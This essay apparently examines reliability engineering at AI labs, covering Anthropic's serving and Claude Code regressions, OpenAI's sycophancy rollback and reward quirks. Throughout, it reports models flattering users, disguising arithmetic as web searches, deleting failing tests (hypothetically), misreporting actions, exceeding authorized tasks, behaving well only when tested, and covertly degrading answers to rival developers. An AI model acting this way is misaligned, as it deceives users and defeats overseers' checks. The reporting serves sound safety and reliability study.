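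The simplest check is to send a fixed request and compare the reply with the expected one. For example, the question might be how many legs humans have, with "Two" as the expected answer. A more thoughtful model might reply that most people have two legs but some have one or none because of an accident, illness or a condition from birth. The test flags this reply as a deviation even though it is a better answer.

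Microsoft's Brendan Burns told a reliability conference in 2025 that Azure, the company's cloud service, evaluates new models by using other language models to judge their output and by checking whether enough employees have clicked "thumbs up". Murphy and Underwood think this helps to eliminate outrageous answers but doesn't clearly show how good a model is. The only method they are sure works is feedback from real users, which they dislike because it makes customers do the testing. User feedback is also weak at detecting misuse, because someone who wanted help with a crime and got it is unlikely to complain.

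Canary releases also have problems. Users' behavior changes over time and affects the model's behavior, so engineers may need to watch for longer than the release schedule allows. Companies tend to run several models at once, and these can influence each other, which may leave no stable baseline for comparison.

Alerts need a measurement whose normal range stays steady. Even response time is difficult to set alerts on, because a model should take longer to summarize hundreds of pages than to answer a short question, and some short questions are hard. Checking an answer for correctness as the model writes it could take about as much computing power as producing it. Engineers can instead use alerts about infrastructure, but Murphy and Underwood warn that these will miss many things that matter.

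Engineers can usually fix the code in ordinary software and release a new version quickly, but training a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months. Even a change to only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, may take days or weeks to make and test systematically. Deciding what to roll back is also hard when engineers don't know exactly what changed. A provider may alter the model, the prompt or the safety filters without changing the product's name, so "GPT-4o" at 18:16 may not be the same system as it was at 16:18.

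Many companies don't monitor quality at all. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey by the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, in which half of the practitioners said they didn't monitor their models' performance in production. The survey covers users of machine learning in general, so it is weak evidence about the few laboratories that train the largest models. When anyone monitors quality, it is usually the users and the staff who built the model. SREs can also do this work, as they did when Google at one point had them run model-quality tests.

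The article brings reliability work close to dangerous behavior when it discusses jailbreaking, the use of carefully written prompts to get around a model's restrictions. Murphy and Underwood believe nobody can currently prevent this in principle. The practical response is to combine defenses, such as strong live monitoring, rules that engineers can introduce quickly, and a backup to switch to. Reliability engineers are good at all of these, provided someone tells them what to look for.

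### OpenAI's research reliability team and what came after it

OpenAI hired Underwood in November 2023 to set up an SRE group for research and training. It already had one for its products. According to DCD, a trade publication about data centers, he said the new team would be involved "from the ground up to the model". Its work would range from chip health to model dynamics, with a special focus on measurement.

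The team lasted less than a year. In September 2024, DCD reported that OpenAI had closed it and laid off Underwood, who wrote that he had been unsuccessful in starting an SRE team within the research organization. The company had advertised jobs on the team a month earlier. An employee who asked not to be named said only Underwood lost his job. His colleagues moved to other research groups, including those for supercomputing, hardware health and post-training, and the SRE team for OpenAI's products continued.

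Underwood said that building a new function remotely, inside a "frenetic research startup", was not one of his strengths. He didn't share his other thoughts about what went wrong, and OpenAI didn't comment. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether reliability engineers can usefully examine models. OpenAI may have objected to having a separate team, or to how this one worked, rather than to the team's interest in the model.

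The job title reappeared in November 2025, when OpenAI advertised for a site reliability engineer in *Site Reliability Engineer, Frontier Systems Infrastructure* (2025). In a related posting that was online in July 2026, *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, OpenAI sought engineers who could cut the time to restart a cluster from hours to minutes, monitor hardware and keep the machines stable during training. The posting doesn't mention the model's behavior.

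Another OpenAI team combines reliability with decisions about the model. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, online in June 2026, describes the group that runs the final stage of reinforcement learning for the models in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. The group decides what goes into the run and then "babysits" it. Its engineers deal with hardware failures and with failures that span model behavior, training data and evaluation systems. Engineers repairing a run may therefore notice that a model has learned a strange behavior. But the posting emphasizes fast, reliable runs, useful agents and tight timelines, and doesn't list tests for dangerous behavior among the duties.

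Underwood joined Anthropic later in 2024 to build a team called AI Reliability Engineering. DCD quotes him inviting people to tell him about problems with Claude's "availability, quality, latency". In the job posting for *Staff Software Engineer, AI Reliability Engineering* that was online in May 2025, Anthropic said the team sets objectives for both serving and training systems, and that candidates should be comfortable with metrics such as model performance. By April 2026, Anthropic had updated the posting to describe objectives only for serving, and it named only availability and latency.

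Job postings are written to recruit, so this change may not mean that the team gave up on quality. Other staff at Anthropic look after training. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, online in June 2026, describes a role split about equally between research and engineering. The people in this role help train new production models, are on call during that training, and investigate problems from broken hardware to training dynamics.

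### The case for dividing the work

Underwood describes a limit on what reliability engineers can do about dangerous behavior. In the podcast, Google's host Steve McGhee recalls that SREs used to speak up for users when another team wanted to launch something harmful, and asks whether they still can. Underwood answers that the harms have become more subtle, and that a company can launch a model that is dangerous only for a few people in very odd circumstances. He says finding such dangers takes sophisticated researchers, a trust-and-safety team, and red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

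Underwood gives the example of a colleague with a PhD who used one of Anthropic's models to break into a computer network from start to finish. The project took four weeks, which he considers quick, but he says an SRE couldn't fit it in before an on-call shift. In 2022 he had predicted, in what he called a wildcard opinion, that SREs would be at the forefront of the ethical issues that AI raises. By the time of the podcast, he was assigning most of that work to specialists.

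Simple arithmetic supports him. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000, an engineer who reads 1,000 conversations at random has about a 1% chance of finding an example. Reading 100,000 would raise the chance to about 63%, and the engineer would still have to recognize the danger. A red team works out which unusual circumstances might trigger the behavior and tests those, rather than sampling at random.

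The division has good reasons besides expertise. An on-call engineer has minutes to respond to a signal whose meaning should be clear. Research on a model's behavior may take weeks and end in disagreement about what the results mean, which paging an engineer won't resolve. If reliability engineers took on this work, they would probably look for a measure that fits on a dashboard, and managers might trust it too much.

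An engineer whose success depends on keeping a run going also has a reason to explain away evidence that it should stop. A separate safety team loses nothing when the chips sit idle. Trading firms separate the staff who can halt trading from the traders, and a laboratory could have the same reason to separate its safety researchers from the engineers who run its clusters.

The specialists can't evaluate a model when the evaluation system is down, and a filter against weapons requests can't work when its server has crashed. In its April 2026 posting, Anthropic includes the reliability of its safeguard models in the job and calls it critical to the company's safety commitments. An SRE may do more for safety by keeping those models running than by looking for dangerous behavior without the training to recognize it. On this view, Yates's silence about model behavior is normal for an engineer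 at a well-organized laboratory.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that other specialists are checking the model for dangerous behavior. Those specialists have to examine the model during training as well as shortly before release, because a hazard found late may take weeks of training to undo. They also need the power to stop a training run or a launch. Underwood says Anthropic makes such decisions through its responsible scaling policy, which ties security controls to what a model can do.

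The groups also have to share information. Suppose an engineer restarts a run with a new version of the grader, and the reward then climbs faster than before. The engineer sees a successful restart. A week later, a safety researcher reads the model's attempts and finds that it has started to cheat, but doesn't know about the restart. Underwood's rule for sorting model faults from systems faults would help only if the two talked to each other. Laboratories do create jobs that involve both groups, such as a research role at OpenAI that includes building training environments with infrastructure teams and "safety/alignment partners".

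Companies can also reorganize or disband the specialist teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior people now have separate responsibility for individual risks.

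TNW gives arguments for and against this arrangement. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who work next to the engineers building a model may learn about problems sooner. But if each group knows about only one kind of risk, nobody may know about all of them, and outsiders can't identify a team responsible for a bad decision.

OpenAI could break up its research reliability team in 2024 with little risk that broken machines would be neglected, because a stopped run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle and somebody soon demands a restart. A run keeps going when a model behaves dangerously, so if a reorganization leaves nobody responsible for a particular behavior, nothing forces anyone to look into it.

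## Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025 and its Claude Code regressions of 2026

In August 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's customers noticed problems that the company's own checks had missed. Both times, users complained for weeks that Claude had become worse, and the company eventually found several overlapping mistakes. The mistakes were in the systems that run the model or in the product around it, not in its training, and the model's weights stayed the same.

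### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers can use it directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The company wants the same quality of answer everywhere, so it has to check each change on many combinations of hardware and software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that those checks missed.

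On August 5, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. Short requests sent there got worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the system spread traffic among servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

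The harm was also uneven because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

On August 25, engineers introduced a faulty configuration on the TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

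Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic says Opus 4.1 had problems from the evening of August 25 to the early hours of August 28. The problems ended when engineers rolled back a software update. The dates match those of the corrupted output, though on Sonnet 4 it continued until September 2.

The remaining bug was in the TPU compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. A new version of Anthropic's code for choosing tokens triggered it. The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as that version's release date.

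| Fault | Introduced | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5, worse from August 29 | During an investigation that began in late August | Fix released September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | By August 28 on the Opus models, September 2 on Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on those dates |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | By September 4 on Haiku 3.5, suspected on Opus 3 by September 12 | Rolled back on those dates |

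Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the new code there too as a precaution. Anthropic announced on September 9 in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two issues. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them.

### How the compiler bug dropped the most probable token

To write a reply, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Very unlikely tokens would sometimes produce nonsense, so Anthropic's software discards them first. It adds up the probabilities, starting with the most likely token, until the total reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and keeps only the tokens it has counted. A customer can also turn off the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which should make the model always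 choose the most probable token.

Ranking takes time because the model is spread over tens of chips, each of which holds only some of the probabilities. Anthropic therefore used a faster method called approximate top-k. Such methods divide the list into buckets, keep the best entries from each bucket and combine them. A fairly good token can be dropped if it shares a bucket with better ones, but the best token overall is always kept because it is also the best in its bucket. The documentation for one version of the operation, TensorFlow's *tf.approx_top_k*, gives a default target of finding 95% of the true top entries. Any errors should affect only tokens that the model would rarely choose.

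In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround for that case. By August 2025, they had traced the problem to rounding. Claude's software calculates token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to only two or three digits, but the TPU's processor natively uses more precise 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler converts some steps to 32 bits and leaves others at 16, so two steps may rank different tokens highest.

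In a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4102, and the next step keeps every token with at least that probability. The second step uses 16-bit numbers, so it rounds the top token's probability to about 0.41016. That is just under the cutoff, so the program discards the most likely token.

On August 26, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the rounding problem. Engineers removed the December workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Without anyone knowing, the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in the approximate ranking, and removing it exposed users to that bug. For certain models and certain numbers of requests running together, the ranking returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

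The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers isolated a short piece of code that gave the right result on a CPU and the wrong one on a TPU, and sent it to the people who had developed the approximate method. The engineers also found that exact ranking had become faster, so they switched to it and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

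### Why the checks missed the bugs

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, hands-on trials by engineers and canary releases. These tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It may write a broken line of code and then fix it, in which case a benchmark records a success even though the user saw the error.

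The misrouting was also hard to detect at first because it affected few requests. Suppose Claude normally scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.3 points. If misrouted requests score only 40%, misrouting 0.8% of them lowers the average by about 0.3 points, and engineers would need more than 60,000 questions to distinguish that from chance. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 6.4 points and easy to see, but only if the test questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic's later decision to run evaluations continuously on its production systems suggests that the test questions often hadn't taken that route.

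Canary releases depend on the same measurements. Engineers also have to suspect the right change. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which was a standard operation.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The reports they had were contradictory because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates.

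Afterward, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version of the software from a broken one. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised tools for investigating reports without compromising users' privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

The postmortem credits Sam McAllister as its writer, but Tang (2025), in *Lessons from Anthropic's retrospective*, wrongly names Todd Underwood. The confusion may come from Underwood's LinkedIn apology, in which he called the summer "rough" and said that Claude had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August (InfoQ, 2025).

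### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code combines a model with a harness, a program that sends the model its instructions, settings and conversation history and carries out the commands the model requests. The regressions had three causes, all in the harness. The API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, worked normally.

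One cause of the Claude Code regressions was a deliberate change to the default for its effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic made it the default on March 4 and told users in a product message. Users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium.

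On April 6, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team was still defending the new default in a forum discussion titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He called it a sweet spot between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. Engineers had known about the tradeoff from the start, so they had no hidden fault to find, but users convinced them that they had judged it wrongly.

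Another cause was a bug in a change meant to reduce the computation needed to resume old conversations. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each recent conversation but discards it after a period of inactivity, so the model has to process the whole conversation again when the user returns. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to drop the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug, Claude Code kept dropping reasoning on every later turn, so Claude worked without a record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the cached copies.

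This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how reasoning appeared on screen, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. When they later asked Claude to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see enough of the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

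Idle sessions are normal for some users, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open sessions that he had left and meant to return to, and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The last cause was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests showed no decline, and the company released the instruction with the new model on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limits reduced performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

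As in 2025, the complaints had at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. The company had started investigating in early March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company initially implied that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power because it didn't have enough. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems had specific technical causes.

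Some users measured Claude Code's behavior themselves. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 sessions and concluded that the model had gone from researching code before editing it to editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). InfoQ finds that the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's three causes, though the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims. Her analysis shows that someone with old records can detect a change in how a model behaves, even without access to the model.

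Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the public version. If a change might make the model less capable, the company will release it gradually and wait longer before giving it to everyone. Anthropic is applying these ordinary SRE practices to the system prompt as well as to code.

Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that the API and the servers were fine. This is consistent with the better production checks it promised in 2025, although it doesn't credit them. The new faults were in a part of the system that such checks wouldn't cover.

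All of the six faults in the two incidents except the routing error involved an attempt to save time or computing power. Someone monitoring only efficiency would have considered the lower effort setting a success, since it produced faster answers and used fewer tokens.

### Departures from a reference

Underwood's argument that reliability engineers should make quality their objective fits these incidents well. But engineers had an advantage in these cases because they could define each fault as a departure from the same model served correctly.

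Engineers could check for the compiler bug by running a calculation on an ordinary processor and comparing the result with the TPU's, without having to decide what Claude ought to tell the user. They could check the idle sessions by comparing the program's behavior with its design, which was to clear the old reasoning once. Testing the word limits required more judgment because someone had to choose the evaluations, but engineers could still run the same model with and without the instruction and see which version did better.

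The lower effort setting fits this description less well, since it worked as designed. A comparison can show that a change made a difference, but people have to decide whether the difference is a fault. Anthropic faced a similar question in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was refusing some requests from people developing rival AI models, or giving them worse answers, without telling them. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company apologized and made the restrictions visible, but kept them. Comparing the model with an unrestricted version would have revealed the difference, but not whether the policy was right.

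A newly trained model has no such reference for its dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways. Its developers can compare it with the previous model, but that model isn't a standard of correctness, because they wanted the new one to differ. For example, Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's wordiness a quirk relative to its predecessor, but also says the wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems. If both models had the same dangerous habit, comparing them would show no change.

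Checks on serving can't fill this gap. If a model had learned to delete failing tests and Anthropic served it perfectly, the model would delete them equally often on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips. Its outputs would match the reference because the reference would also delete failing tests.

One complaint from April 2026 may have involved a disposition of the model. Cherny, who posts as bcherny, read five conversations that a user had submitted as feedback. The user had set effort to high, and the harness had sent that setting correctly with every request. But Opus 4.6 decides how long to think at each step, and it hadn't reasoned at all on the steps where it invented facts, such as a software version number. Cherny suggested forcing a fixed amount of reasoning and passed the problem to the model team. One user reported that fixing the amount helped enormously, while another kept getting poor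 results. The postmortem doesn't list this problem among its three causes.

If the model was thinking too little, restoring an earlier version of the harness wouldn't correct its judgment. Engineers also have no correct amount of reasoning to look up for each question. They can count invented facts, but they have to decide for themselves how many are too many.

The difference also affects repairs. Anthropic could fix its serving and product faults without retraining Claude, by restoring old code, changing a setting or deleting a sentence. When training produces an unwanted disposition, developers can go back to an older model, as OpenAI did in 2025, but they still have to work out what to change in the next one.

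## Two reward signals that changed OpenAI's models

OpenAI went back to an older model in April 2025 because an update had taught ChatGPT to flatter its users. A year later, the company explained why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins. In both cases the machines worked, the training finished, and the models learned behavior that their reward signals favored. OpenAI withdrew the 2025 update within days, but it was still suppressing mentions of goblins about five months after it first counted them.

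### How separate changes added up to flattery

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, engineers tested many small post-training changes separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated it.

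According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after an answer. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so OpenAI had good reason to want this information, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

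Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Giving one signal more weight reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. In this update, it included validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

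A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The weight given to user feedback determines which answer gets the higher total.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
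|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move 20% of the weight to user feedback, an engineer who tests either one alone will find that the honest answer still scores higher. With both in place, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals. The company also called its explanation an early assessment. For example, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

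### What the checks found before release

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH won because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

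HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

| Check | Result for the April update | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions | Generally good | Favored launch |
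| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Could have blocked the launch |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | Favored launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Something felt slightly off | Overruled |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | None |

The two accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed it there without listing it in the formal test results. If OpenAI's leaders knew of that discussion, they overruled a warning about a named problem, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague impression.

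The A/B test worked like a canary release, since only a small number of users got the new model at first. When Anthropic's canary releases missed its serving bugs later that year, the measurements had shown too little, whereas OpenAI's test clearly favored the worse model. The test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. But OpenAI had just used the same kind of clicks as a reward in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should earn more of them in a test, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering.

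A better check would use a measure that wasn't a training target. For instance, testers could show a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether its opinion changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but it hadn't yet made their work part of the launch process.

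### Rolling back to a version that also flattered

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports, including one in which the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

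By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it began fully rolling back the update. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The rollback removed HH within five days, but its replacement, GG, first released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were annoying in this way, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing its improvements in math, science and coding.

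ChatGPT had shown signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They weren't yet looking for signs of psychological distress.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital, and three died. HH was in use for only a few days of the spring and summer their article covers, so it can't explain all of these cases. The count doesn't establish that sycophancy caused each crisis, but it suggests that OpenAI should have been worried about more than one bad update.

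### OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavior

In April 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had some evaluations for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The experts' doubts about HH couldn't formally block its launch either. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

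On May 2, OpenAI promised that its safety review would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' opinions, and even if A/B tests were favorable. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

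Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's account read like a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". OpenAI's promise is less precise than Google's example error budget policy, which sets a numerical limit and names the person who settles disputes. OpenAI gave no score at which a launch must stop and didn't say who would decide. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for outside verification.

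Later launches provide some evidence of whether OpenAI kept its word. The company did begin to measure sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model in August 2025, reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test in which lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the fast version were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

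OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. This addressed the problem directly, but it makes the test less independent. If the grader doesn't detect subtle flattery, training may leave it in place or even encourage it, and a similar grader will miss it in the test too. Outside evidence therefore helps. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and a group of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

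The system card doesn't set a sycophancy score that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI went further with two related risks that October, when it created evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. By the time it released GPT-5.1 the next month, it had made both part of its standard safety review before deployment. The commercial pressure that had favored HH remained. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

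### Problems the launch tests missed

A rule that blocks launches over bad behavior only works if someone finds the behavior before launch. GPT-5.1 used its web search tool to do arithmetic and presented this to the user as a search, a behavior OpenAI named "calculator hacking". OpenAI had promised to treat deception as launch-blocking, but its tests didn't reveal this behavior, so it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another gap in its tests, which led the company to pause employees' access to a model in 2026.

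OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method the company has since developed, which it says would have caught calculator hacking. Researchers take recent conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying information and the old model's last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the new answers for both known and new kinds of bad behavior. This resembles a canary release, except that no user sees the new model's answers, so user approval can't distort the outcome.

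*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how accurately the simulation predicted bad behavior in several models in the GPT-5 series. It correctly predicted whether a kind of bad behavior would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency later changed by at least half. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13. But the simulation's forecasts of the rates of 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

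The forecast's worst error was on calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues predicted GPT-5.4 would do 1.7 times in 100,000 answers. The actual figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which they may be able to fix. Anyone who used the forecast to decide on a launch would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 21. The method also can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

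OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though it was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when the company simulated how it would behave as an internal coding agent. This may be compatible with OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat behavior as a possible reason to stop a launch. The promise left room to decide that a problem was minor, so outsiders can't tell from a worse score whether the company broke it.

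OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the company has kept its promise. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

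According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it is difficult to make a model persist through obstacles and still stay within its limits. So OpenAI gave up a more capable product at least partly because of deception, as it had said it would.

OpenAI did so under unusual pressure, after its agents had broken into another company's systems over the summer. One such decision can't show what OpenAI would do under less pressure. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. OpenAI didn't name the evaluations, so nobody outside the company can compare the results with a threshold.

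Some critics also doubt the tests that earlier models passed. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the launch irresponsible because the model was very good at recognizing tests and might have behaved well only for that reason. It also cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people in a setting like those of the summer's incidents. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, a launch-blocking rule based on those tests gives much less protection.

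### How goblins spread from one personality

The goblins came from a reward that OpenAI designed for a small part of ChatGPT. Users could choose among several personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company used a reward signal for the right style to train its models to follow this prompt. The signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures, which no one had intended.

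OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and those of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, and OpenAI didn't find the cause until after it launched GPT-5.4 the following year.

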